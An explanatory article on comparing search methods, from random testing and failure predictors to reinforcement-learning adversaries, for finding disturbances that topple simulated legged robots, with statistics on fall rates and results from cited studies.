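# Comparing search algorithms for disturbances that make legged robots fall

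## What does a search for fall-inducing disturbances involve?

Most legged robots stay upright only because a program called the controller corrects their balance many times a second. Before such a robot works near people, its makers need to know what would knock it over. Pushing real robots until they fall is slow and breaks hardware, so much of the testing takes place in physics simulators. There a tester can add a disturbance, such as a shove, a false sensor reading or an error in a joint's torque, and see whether the robot falls. Search algorithms automate this process by trying a disturbance, measuring how close the robot came to falling, and using the result to pick the next one.

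Walking programs that perform well on average still need this testing. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at the robot maker ANYbotics warn that rare but serious failures can persist in programs with high average success. They designed a training method to reduce such failures, but their simulated four-legged robot still had torso collisions in 4.81% of episodes on a mix of terrain weighted towards more difficult ground.

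### The controller, the simulator and the rollout

A controller reads the robot's sensors and a command, such as a walking speed, and sends actions to the joints. Engineers call a controller trained with machine learning a policy. In *iGPC*, Muraleedharan, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It outputs a target angle for each of 29 joints 50 times a second, and a simple feedback loop at each joint turns the gap between target and actual angle into torque. The simulator advances the physics 200 times a second, or four times per decision, so a ten-second trial takes 500 decisions and 2,000 physics steps.

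A rollout is one trial, from the start until the robot falls or reaches the time limit. Rollouts are the natural unit for measuring how much computation a search uses, because they usually take up most of its computing time.

Most searches treat the controller and the simulator together as a black box. The algorithm inputs a disturbance and gets back a record of the robot's motion, without using the equations in between or their derivatives. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that methods that reason about a system's internals can prove that no failure exists, but they scale badly and generally can't handle neural networks with millions of weights. If a black-box search finds no fall, the tester can grow more confident with each rollout but cannot conclude that the controller is safe.

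A fall in simulation also leaves some doubt about whether the real robot would fall, because simulated contacts, friction and motors are approximations. A fall that happens only because of errors in these approximations is a simulator artefact.

### Disturbances and their budget

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) disturbed ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by applying forces to it, corrupting its estimate of its own orientation, and giving it hazardous speed commands. They limited the size and rate of change of each disturbance. Their example of a useless test is a force of 10,000 N on a 50 kg robot. Limits like these make up the disturbance budget, which the search must stay within.

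Limits on disturbances are easiest to defend when measurements support them. Shi and colleagues allowed orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, and motion-capture recordings showed that the robot's estimator was off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. They also let each disturbance value change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, which rules out a force that flips instantly from full left to full right.

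The severity of a push depends on both its force and how long it lasts. Force times duration gives the impulse, in newton-seconds (N·s), and impulse divided by the robot's mass gives the sudden change in its velocity. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) equates a change of 3.0 m/s on a Unitree G1 with 99 N·s, which implies a mass of 33 kg.

A tester could make the same controller look sturdy or fragile by moving the limit by 1 m/s. In simulated tests by Muraleedharan and colleagues, a G1 that relied on its legs alone received two pushes per trial. It fell in 12 of 512 trials when the pushes changed its velocity by 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, in 94 at 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, and in 207 at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s.

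### A running example in two versions

In a simple example, a 33 kg humanoid walks forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s for 10 seconds, with a controller that acts 50 times a second. Shi and colleagues used this speed in one of their tests. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) also used it, for ten-second runs of a two-legged robot named Cassie.

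In version A, the robot receives a single push described by four numbers: direction, start time, force and duration. The push can come from any side at any moment, with a force of up to 300 N for up to 0.2 seconds. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports that a different humanoid, standing still, used its ankles to absorb pushes of 50–100 N and had to take a step at 200–300 N. The hardest push allowed delivers an impulse of 60 N·s and changes the robot's velocity by about 1.8 m/s. If Muraleedharan and colleagues' figures carry over to another controller, which is far from certain, such pushes should topple a decent one only occasionally.

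In version B, a horizontal force acts on the trunk for the whole walk, and the tester may change its two components at every control step. The forces are much smaller, at most 40 N forwards or backwards and 20 N sideways. These ranges are the ones Weng and colleagues used on Cassie, and the limit on how fast the force can change comes from Shi and colleagues. A tester who fixes all the forces in advance must choose 1,000 numbers, two for each of the 50 control steps per second over 10 seconds.

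Trying ten values for each number takes 10,000 rollouts in version A, which has 4 numbers, and 10<sup>1000</sup> in version B, which has 1,000. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained each of their controllers for about 590 million simulated control steps, equivalent to 1.18 million rollouts of 500 steps, so the full grid for version A would take less than 1% as many steps. No computer will ever finish the grid for version B. Practical algorithms do not search by grid, but the growth affects them too. Corso and colleagues name the exponential growth of the search space with the length of the trial as the biggest drawback of optimizing over whole disturbance sequences.

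Testers can shorten the list, but each way of doing so removes disturbances from the search, and fast sequences timed to the robot's footfalls are among the first to be lost. If the force in version B stays constant for a second at a time, 20 numbers remain. Weng and colleagues went further and used a single force per run, on for a second and off for a second; in whole newtons, their ranges contain only 3,321 such forces. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) describes a search for one torque error per driven joint, so the list stays the same length however long the robot walks. Corso and colleagues describe a compromise from work on other systems, in which an outer loop varies the length of the list and an inner loop looks for the worst disturbance of that length.

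### Scoring a rollout

Write $x$ for a disturbance, $B$ for the set of disturbances inside the budget, $f(x)$ for the rollout that results, and $J$ for a fall score, a number that rises as the robot comes closer to falling. The search problem is then

$$\max_{x \in B} \; J(f(x)).$$

Corso and colleagues reverse the sign of the score and minimize it. They also require a threshold that the score crosses exactly when the robot falls. If the starting pose or sensor noise varies, the same push may topple the robot in one rollout but not in others. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* handles this by averaging several rollouts for each candidate, which increases the computation in proportion to the number of rollouts.

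The threshold depends on what counts as a fall, and researchers define falls differently. Weng and colleagues count any contact between the ground and a part other than the feet. Muraleedharan and colleagues require the knee, pelvis, torso or head to press on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row. A robot that catches itself on one hand has therefore fallen under the first definition but not the second. Lee and colleagues count a fall if the torso makes contact, the robot's base drops below 0.30 m, or the robot pitches or rolls past about 53 degrees, so a deep lean counts even if the robot would have recovered. Fall rates from different papers therefore do not measure quite the same event. The running example uses Muraleedharan and colleagues' criterion.

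The simplest score gives 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else, which makes it nearly useless for guiding a search. Suppose the first hundred pushes in version A all leave the robot standing, but one tilts the trunk by 3 degrees and another by 35. The 35-degree push is the better one to continue from, but both score 0. Most of the budget goes to pushes that all score 0, so the algorithm does no better than random guessing until it happens to find a fall.

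Trunk tilt supplies the missing slope. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between the trunk and the vertical at step $t$, in degrees, and set

$$J = \begin{cases} 180 & \text{if the robot fell} \\ \max_t \theta_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Now the two pushes score 3 and 35, and every fall outranks every near miss. The tilt is easy to compute because simulators report the direction of gravity relative to the trunk. Its vertical component $g_z$ is −1 when the trunk is upright and 0 when it is horizontal, so $\theta = \arccos(-g_z)$. Shi and colleagues put $g_z$ directly into the reward for their trained attacker. Ovinnikov and colleagues also use it, but their tilt cost stays at zero until the trunk passes 60 degrees. That works for flagging dangerous training conditions, which is their purpose, but as a fall score it would leave the 3-degree and 35-degree pushes tied.

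A search guided by tilt will favour topples over collapses, because a robot whose knees buckle can sink with its trunk upright. A height limit like Lee and colleagues' catches that kind of fall. Adding trunk height to the score helps only if the units are comparable. Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the largest values can dominate a combined measure. A drop of 0.3 metres would add almost nothing to a score that also counts a tilt of 30 degrees. A stronger push does not always earn a higher score either. In one of the conditions Weng and colleagues tested, Cassie fell under a sideways force of 10 N but withstood 20 N.

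### One fall, many kinds of fall, or a fall rate

A tester may only want to know whether any disturbance in the budget makes the robot fall. Researchers call this falsification, and the search can stop at the first fall. In a stricter variant, the tester looks for the most likely fall, which requires a probability distribution $p(x)$ over disturbances.

A developer who has to repair the controller needs more than one example of a fall. Falls that share a cause or unfold in a similar way, such as sideways falls after a push from the left, form a failure mode, and a controller may have several. Plain maximization is badly suited to finding them all because the score doesn't reward looking for other falls once the search has found one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the drawback of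 falsification methods in general, and Shi and colleagues saw it on their robot, where each training run of their attacker settled on one strategy. Quality-diversity algorithms instead keep a grid of solutions, sorted by descriptive features, and look for the best solution in each cell. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies this idea to terrains that defeat walking robots. In version A, the features might be the direction of the push and the foot on the ground at that moment.

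Estimating how often the robot falls is a different kind of task, known as risk estimation. The quantity sought is

$$P_{\text{fall}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the robot falls under } x\}\big],$$

the share of falls when disturbances arrive as $p$ prescribes. Counting the falls in an ordinary search does not give this number. If 300 of 1,000 rollouts ended in a fall, that mostly reflects how well the search was aiming. Importance sampling corrects for the aim. It draws disturbances from a second distribution $q$ that favours falls, and multiplies each fall by $p(x)/q(x)$ before averaging. The correction holds only if $q$ gives some chance to every fall that $p$ allows.

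*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making failure probability estimation the goal, since a good estimate also yields single failures and the most likely failure. For pushes, though, $p$, the assumed probability distribution over disturbances, is hard to justify. A tester can defend a 300 N limit far more easily than a claim about how often a robot in a warehouse will be shoved from the left with a force of 250 N.

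### Disturbances fixed in advance or chosen during the trial

Every push in version A is an open-loop disturbance, meaning the tester fixes it before the trial and doesn't adjust it to what the robot does. Version B also permits a state-feedback adversary, a program $\pi$ that reads the robot's state $s_t$ at each step and picks the next force, $x_t = \pi(s_t)$. When searching for such an adversary, the algorithm looks for a program instead of a list of forces. In Shi and colleagues' simplest test, the adversary read 48 numbers about the robot and its command and returned two force components.

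The advantage comes from reuse, not from having fewer numbers to set, since a small neural network can easily have more than 1,000 weights. Each rollout contains 500 decisions to learn from, and a force that upsets the robot as it leans left on one foot at second 2 will probably do so again at second 7. Corso and colleagues expect such programs to be easier to optimize than whole sequences in long trials, and better at handling randomness. But they caution that training needs many samples and can be brittle.

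The two kinds of disturbance also test different things. A gust of wind doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, but a person wrestling with the robot might time a push to the moment it lifts a foot. Weng and colleagues base the choice on the purpose of the test. Open-loop testing suits a tester who wants to cover the whole space of disturbances, and a feedback rule suits testing a robot that must cope with a particular kind of opponent or crowd.

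Four families of algorithm are used for these searches. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary by trial and error to choose forces, based on the robot's current state, that make it fall. Evolutionary and cross-entropy methods draw a batch of disturbances, keep the highest-scoring ones and draw the next batch near them. Bayesian optimization, used in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose each new rollout. Gradient methods replace the black-box simulator with a differentiable one, which computes how the score changes with each number in the disturbance.

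| Form of the problem | What the search sets | Families that look practical |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 numbers | Bayesian optimization; evolutionary and cross-entropy methods |
| Version B, fixed in advance | 1,000 numbers | Gradients; evolutionary methods, with many rollouts or a shorter list |
| Version B, chosen during the trial | The weights of a program | Reinforcement learning |

These pairings come from reasoning about the algorithms, not from comparing them on a robot. A few hundred rollouts can be enough for a statistical model to cover four dimensions, but they are far too few for 1,000. A differentiable simulator can compute all 1,000 derivatives in one backward pass through the rollout, though the derivatives may not remain useful when feet strike the ground. Reinforcement learning could also handle version A, but a program that makes only one decision per trial gains little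 from observing the robot.

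## How many falls does random testing miss?

Random testing, which does no searching, is the baseline that all four families of search have to beat. The tester draws disturbances from a fixed distribution, runs one rollout for each and counts the falls. Earlier results don't influence later draws, so all the rollouts can run at once, and the share of falls is an unbiased estimate of the fall rate under that distribution. Random testing works less well when falls are rare.

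### Random pushes in current practice

Random pushes remain a common test. In *HANDOFF*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the velocity of a simulated Unitree G1 every one to three seconds by random amounts of up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. Every version of their controller stayed upright when they quadrupled that limit. At six times the original limit, the full version stayed upright 95% of the time, compared with 41% for a version trained without balance rewards or practice at getting up.

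In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used random pushes to make a G1 fall so that it could learn to land without breaking its head or hands. They changed the torso's velocity by up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways, combined these pushes with faults such as foot slips and control delays, and collected 81,920 simulated trajectories. They also pushed the real robot from several directions as it walked.

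Other tests fix the size of the push. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) describes 1,024 simulated runs in which a humanoid's velocity jumped every five seconds by 5 m/s along its forward axis or 3 m/s sideways. Lee and colleagues tested seven sizes from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in four directions, which ensures many strong pushes but leaves out diagonal ones. The standards body ASTM said it began work on *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) because no standard existed.

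The choice of distribution affects how often random testing tries strong pushes. Suppose a tester draws the force and duration in version A independently and uniformly, from 0 to 300 N and from 0 to 0.2 seconds. The average impulse is then 15 N·s, a quarter of the maximum. Only about 0.5% of pushes exceed 54 N·s, which is 90% of the maximum, so a thousand random pushes would include about five that strong.

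### What a test without falls can show

Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn disturbance makes the robot fall. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all end without a fall is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one fall}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| True fall rate | 200 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% | over 99% |
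| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Running $1/p$ rollouts produces one fall on average, but about 37% of the time it produces none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall takes about $3/p$ rollouts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fall rate after a test without falls. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

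$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. For robots, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

The Clopper-Pearson bound used in *CORE-RL* (2026) extends the idea to tests in which the robot does fall in some trials. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the fall probability $p$ at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of falls or fewer. In *Workhorse* (2026), a simulated humanoid carrying boxes fell in 1 of 100 episodes without pushes and 15 of 100 with pushes, which gives upper bounds of about 5% and 22%.

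*SafeMind* (Zhang, Shu and Mo, 2026) reports no failures in 200 episodes in which a four-legged robot was pushed with 50 N. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is therefore at most about 1.5%, or one failure in 67 episodes. At that rate, a robot pushed this hard ten times a day would fail about once a week. The test is better evidence that the controller improves on its rivals, which failed in 3–8% of episodes. A controller with a 3% failure rate would get through 200 episodes without failing only about 0.2% of the time. The robot was also outside at least one of its safety limits in 1.14% of time steps, which the failure count doesn't show.

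These bounds hold only for disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test. Yang and colleagues saw no falls in 2,500 simulated object-handling trials, which gives a bound of 0.12% for those tasks but none for the robot's response to pushes. *Physical AI* adds that trials can be correlated, for instance through a shared setup, and then provide less information than the same number of independent trials. A robot that rarely falls in random tests may also still fall when pushes are chosen to topple it. Shi and colleagues saw no falls in 1,000 standard random trials of a controller that their trained adversary toppled every time.

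Version A shows how random testing can miss a serious weakness. Suppose the robot always falls when a push has an impulse above 54 N·s, comes from within a particular 36-degree arc, and lands during a particular tenth of the stride. Only about one random push in 19,000 meets all three conditions. A test of 1,000 rollouts has a 5% chance of finding the weakness, and about 58,000 rollouts are needed for a 95% chance.

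Running 58,000 rollouts is practical with a modern simulator. At 500 control steps each, they total 29 million steps, about 5% of what Ovinnikov and colleagues used to train each controller. For a fall that happens once in a million rollouts, the same confidence would take about 1.5 billion steps, two and a half times as many as the training. Guided search is much more useful when falls are that rare or each rollout is slow.

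### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Some falls were already too rare in 2018 to find with a practical amount of random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained simulated humanoids with 21 joints to stand. Each episode started from a different standing pose and counted as a failure if the head dropped below 0.7 m. The poses came from recordings of another trained agent, and the team discarded recordings that ended in a fall so that every starting pose would be feasible.

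The median agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a failure, more than the roughly 300,000 used for training. A tester who stopped after 10,000 would have had a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

The finished agent failed too rarely to train a failure predictor, so the team used data from weaker versions of it. Agents fall more often earlier in training, and the training procedure also added random noise to their actions, which made them less reliable. Using the last 200,000 training episodes, the team trained a neural network to estimate the chance of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise. They also designed the predictor to give higher estimates for poses unlike any in those episodes, so that the search wouldn't ignore them.

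The search drew 10,000 random poses, used the predictor to rank them by risk and ran an episode from the riskiest, repeating this until the agent fell. Ranking poses took little computation compared with simulating episodes. The team compared this search with random testing and with replaying the poses that had caused failures in training. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure in each of five agents.

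| Method | Easiest agent | Median | Hardest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Replaying old failures | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| Failure predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

Replay did badly on one agent because the agent had learned to handle every pose that had made it fall in training. Replaying those poses found no failures, so the method had to switch to random ones. The predictor could still find new poses that resembled the old failures. It needed a median of 33 episodes when choosing from 10,000 candidate poses and 173 when choosing from 1,000.

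The predictor reduced search time by a smaller factor than it reduced the number of episodes. Finding a failure took an expected 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including training, the search with the predictor was 61 times faster.

Random testing was also a poor way to tell good agents from bad ones. The team compared 50 versions of an agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes spread across them, 36 versions had never failed, so the team could not rank those 36. When the team ran 160,000 episodes on each version, all but two failed at least once. The team could not simply pick the latest version, because it was not reliably the safest. Using the predictor, the team chose a version that was more than three times as robust as the one it chose using random testing.

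The method relies on old and new agents failing in related ways. If the finished controller has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, their records may not reveal it. This does not seem to have been a serious problem for the humanoids. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor with importance sampling to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. They checked the estimates against 20 million random episodes, and the estimates would have been unreliable if the predictor had overlooked a large group of failures. In case the predictor does miss failures, they suggest running random tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

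These numbers don't carry over directly to push testing, because the search chose starting poses rather than pushes. A version for pushes would need training records that included pushes of similar strength. Records from a controller trained with velocity changes of up to 0.5 m/s might be of little use for finding falls at 3 m/s. The comparison also left out searches guided by a graded fall score. The team recorded only whether the robot fell, and expected methods such as cross-entropy search to do poorly with so little information. A score based on trunk tilt could narrow the gap.

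### From finding failures to training on them

Ovinnikov and colleagues cite this work as a search for rare failures, but use their own predictions to choose what a robot should practise. Their method, Predictive Safety Curricula, assigns a penalty to steep tilts, to legs folded too close to the body, and to thighs or shanks touching the terrain. From the robot's current state, a safety critic network predicts 32 values for the penalty still to come, ranging from the mildest outcome to the worst. The method scores an episode's conditions by averaging the two worst values, then averaging that figure over the episode.

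The training program then picks high-scoring terrain more often. It also replays high-scoring random events, which can include pushes or changes in friction. It samples uniformly 30% of the time so that the robot still gets some practice on every available terrain setting. The reward for walking stays the same, and the robot does not need the critic after training.

The 10% of states that the critic rated riskiest included about 69% of those that led to a torso collision within two seconds. Averaged over six training runs, the method had a 4.81% failure rate on harder terrain, compared with 6.19% for a rival that favours terrain where the robot's performance is changing fastest. It is less clear whether prediction caused the improvement. Ranking conditions by costs already observed gave a success rate only 1.7 percentage points lower across all test conditions, and the gap varied so much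 between runs that it could be due to chance.

The team also tested the controllers on real ANYmal robots. On a 25 cm step, shank collisions occurred in 29.0% of crossings with the same rival controller and 10.7% with the new one, over 300 crossings each. Foot scuffs doubled, from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings, probably because the safety cost did not include them. On a staircase, shank collisions occurred in 33 of 50 trials with the company's standard controller and in none with the new one. By the rule for clean tests, the new controller's true collision rate on the staircase could still be as high as 5.8%.

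## How does a reinforcement-learning adversary learn to topple a robot?

The searches described so far choose the push or the starting pose before the robot moves. In version B of the running example, a state-feedback adversary can instead choose each force as the robot walks. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning starts by pushing more or less at random. After each batch of rollouts, a training algorithm makes the adversary more likely to apply the forces that brought the robot closer to a fall when it encounters similar states.

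### Training both sides at once

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes an early design that used the adversary to improve controllers rather than test finished ones. The team trained two programs in the same simulator. The controller moved the joints of a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, and the adversary applied forces to the body's feet. The team alternated between updating the controller for several iterations with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the controller fixed. At each step, the controller received a reward $r$ for doing its task well and the adversary received $-r$, which made the training a zero-sum game.

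The team reasoned that errors in simulated friction or mass act on a robot much like extra forces, so training against an adversary should help with those errors too. The best two-legged walker trained this way scored 5,854 in tests without disturbances, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained normally. On a one-legged hopper, the two methods scored about the same, 3,590 with the adversary and 3,614 without.

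Joint training can fail if the adversary improves too quickly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* explains that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and can even make the controller less robust. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) saw this on a simulated four-legged robot in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. Their controller from plain joint training failed immediately under random forces of up to 100 N, regardless of terrain. Joint training worked once they limited how much performance the controller could lose to a push of a given strength.

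A tester avoids the problem by training only the adversary and keeping the controller fixed. Pinto and colleagues evaluated their controllers this way, training a new adversary against each one.

### The controller becomes part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a program acts on an environment, which returns a new state and a reward. For the adversary, the environment is the simulator together with the controller under test. Each control step of version B runs as follows:

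1. The adversary reads the robot's state, such as its tilt, velocity and joint angles, and outputs a force within the budget.
2. The controller reads its sensors as usual and outputs target angles for the joints.
3. The simulator advances the physics by 0.02 seconds under both the force and the joint commands.
4. The training program calculates the adversary's reward from the new state and stores the step.

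Write $\mu$ for the controller and $P(s' \mid s, a, x)$ for the probability that the robot moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when the controller takes action $a$ and the adversary applies force $x$. Because $\mu$ is fixed, its actions average out:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\big[P(s' \mid s, a, x)\big].$$

The next state now depends only on the current state and the force, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the adversary. If the disturbance is a sensor error $\delta$ instead of a force, the controller receives $s + \delta$ in place of $s$, and everything else stays the same.

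The adversary can also topple robots whose controllers aren't neural networks, because its training method is a black-box search, which doesn't need access to the controller's internals. Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, that used model predictive control. This kind of controller plans the robot's next movements by repeatedly solving an optimization problem.

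### A reward for falls

Shi and colleagues gave their adversary the following reward at every step on which the robot had not yet failed:

$$r_t = -1 + c_{\text{tilt}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}} \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\text{lim}}} - 1\right)$$

The −1 at each step gives the adversary a higher score for earlier falls. Without discounting, which gives later steps less weight, an adversary that topples the robot after 69 steps loses 69 points, and one that leaves it standing for all 500 steps loses 500. But on its own, this term has the same weakness as a yes-or-no fall score.

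The other three terms supply the missing guidance. The first uses $g_z$, the measure of tilt introduced with the fall score, and rises as the trunk tilts. The second rises with the speed $\omega$ at which the trunk rolls and pitches. The third measures how far any joint torque $\tau_j$ exceeds a set limit. In an experiment with false commands and orientation errors, the weights for causing falls were 0.1, 0.05 and 5. At these weights, a 30-degree tilt adds only 0.013 per step compared with standing upright, rocking at 2 radians per second adds 0.2, and one joint 10% over its limit adds 0.5.

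These weights could also reward an adversary for straining joints without toppling the robot. A joint 20% over its limit adds 1 point per step, which cancels the penalty for leaving the robot standing. An adversary that could keep a joint in this state indefinitely would gain nothing by ending the trial. Testers should therefore track the number of falls during training as well as the reward.

### How training improves the adversary

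Shi and colleagues trained the adversary with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that engineers also use to train walking controllers. The adversary's network outputs a probability distribution over forces, so the adversary tries slightly different forces in similar states. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total future reward from each state. A force's advantage, $A_t$, is the total reward that actually followed it minus the value function's prediction.

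Suppose the robot is leaning left on one foot and the value function predicts a return of −300. The adversary pushes 18 N to the left, the robot falls soon afterwards, and the return over the rest of the rollout is −120. The advantage is +180, so PPO makes that push more likely in similar states. It makes a push less likely when the return is lower than predicted.

PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the adversary. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a force under the updated network divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

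$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a successful push more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit in that update. This stops a single lucky fall from dominating, but it also makes training slow. PPO learns only from rollouts by the latest version of the adversary, so it discards each batch after a few updates and simulates a new one.

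### Preventing forces that jump between extremes

Adversaries trained with only this reward tended to switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang behaviour. The reward does not penalise force, so the hardest allowed push in the best direction usually earns the most reward. But such sequences are poor models of real disturbances, because the orientation errors that Shi and colleagues recorded on their robot did not often swing between positive and negative.

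The rate limit described earlier is one remedy. Under version B's sideways limit of 20 N, the force can change by at most 2 N per step, so going from full left to full right takes at least 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

The second remedy is a smoothness penalty on the adversary's network. A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For a network of fully connected layers with common activation functions, the layers' weight matrices $W_i$ give an upper bound:

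$$L \le \prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty .$$

$\lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights leading into any one unit of the layer. If three layers have values of 2, 3 and 4, the bound is their product, 24. If no input changes by more than 0.01, no output can change by more than 0.24. Shi and colleagues multiplied this product by a coefficient $\lambda$ and added the result to the training loss, which pushes the weights down. The adversary still toppled the robot in simulation, with forces that varied smoothly.

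The penalty cannot replace the rate limit, because it restricts how strongly the force responds to the robot's state but not how fast the force changes over time. When a foot hits the ground, the measured joint velocities jump, and the force may jump with them. If $\lambda$ were too large, the adversary would hardly react to the robot at all.

### Results against a simple controller

The first target of Shi and colleagues was a small network that walked ANYmal over flat ground at 0.4 m/s. It could not see the terrain and had not practised with random pushes. The adversary could push the trunk with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. For comparison, the team ran four standard push tests with forces from the same range:

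- a random force that stayed constant throughout the trial
- random forces at a rate of one every two seconds
- forces of maximum strength in random directions, at the same rate
- a random shove lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary always succeeded. If each test had 1,000 trials, the true fall rate under each could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three.

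The adversary's advantage must lie in when and where it pushed rather than how hard, since the third test pushed as hard as the limits allowed. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage comes from reacting to the robot, because the adversary could also change its force at every control step, while the standard tests changed theirs every 100 steps or not at all. Testing a force sequence that was fixed in advance but could change at every step would have helped to separate the two explanations.

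The team also ran a contest with 100 volunteers with a background in robotics. Each had five minutes to topple the same simulated robot with a joystick, which controlled pushes of up to 100 N per axis and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Three of them succeeded. For a fairer comparison, the team trained another adversary that received no information about the robot's joints and could change its output only five times a second. It toppled the robot after 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds for the three successful volunteers. The robot was also rolling faster when it fell, at 5.0 radians per second compared with 1.5 to 2.8 in the volunteers' falls.

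The volunteers had far less practice than the adversary. Together they had 500 minutes, or 3,000 ten-second rollouts. A simulator running 4,096 robots in parallel produces that much experience in about seven seconds of simulated time. The contest shows that even specialists rarely find these falls by hand, but it doesn't measure how efficient reinforcement learning is.

Neither comparison included another search algorithm. The team did not test Bayesian optimization or CMA-ES, the best-known evolutionary method for problems of this kind, with the same force limits and number of rollouts. The study therefore shows that a learned adversary can beat standard push tests and people, but not whether it can beat other search algorithms.

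The team trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, but an adversary with the same limit still toppled it. To compare the two controllers, they gave the adversary the current force limit as an extra input and varied that limit during training. They could then lower the limit step by step until the robot stayed up, without training a new adversary for each value. The controller trained with random pushes withstood higher limits than the one trained without them, and further training against the adversary raised the limits again. These limits are upper bounds on what a controller can withstand, because a better adversary might topple it with less force.

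### Combined disturbances against a stronger controller

The second target had carried ANYmal through the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. This controller senses the terrain and has a memory of recent steps. Its designers trained it for difficult ground, and it rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues allowed the adversary three kinds of disturbance:

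| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| False walking commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 radians per second turning |
| Errors in estimated orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N |

Adversaries limited to pushes, sensor errors or commands alone did not topple the robot, but those that combined any two or all three did. The combined adversaries had to choose more numbers at each step, which made the search harder, but the extra options more than made up for this. A tester who checks each kind of disturbance separately could therefore pass a controller that fails when two mild problems coincide.

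The three unsuccessful searches don't prove that the controller can withstand each kind of disturbance alone, since a search with a different reward or longer training might have found a fall. The robot also stayed up when the team scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, but this doesn't prove that it can withstand all errors of that size. The errors came from an adversary trained for 3 degrees, and one trained for 2 degrees might have used them differently.

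On stairs, the adversary used false commands to turn the robot and bring it to the edge of the stairs before making it fall. No push test would include this strategy. On flat ground, the adversary attacked directly.

### Why negating the controller's reward may fail

The obvious reward for an adversary is the negative of the controller's own, as in the zero-sum game of Pinto and colleagues. It spares the tester from designing a new one. Shi and colleagues compared it with their own reward and with versions that left out individual terms:

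| Adversary's reward | Iterations until training settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| Without the penalty for leaving the robot standing | 280 | No |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
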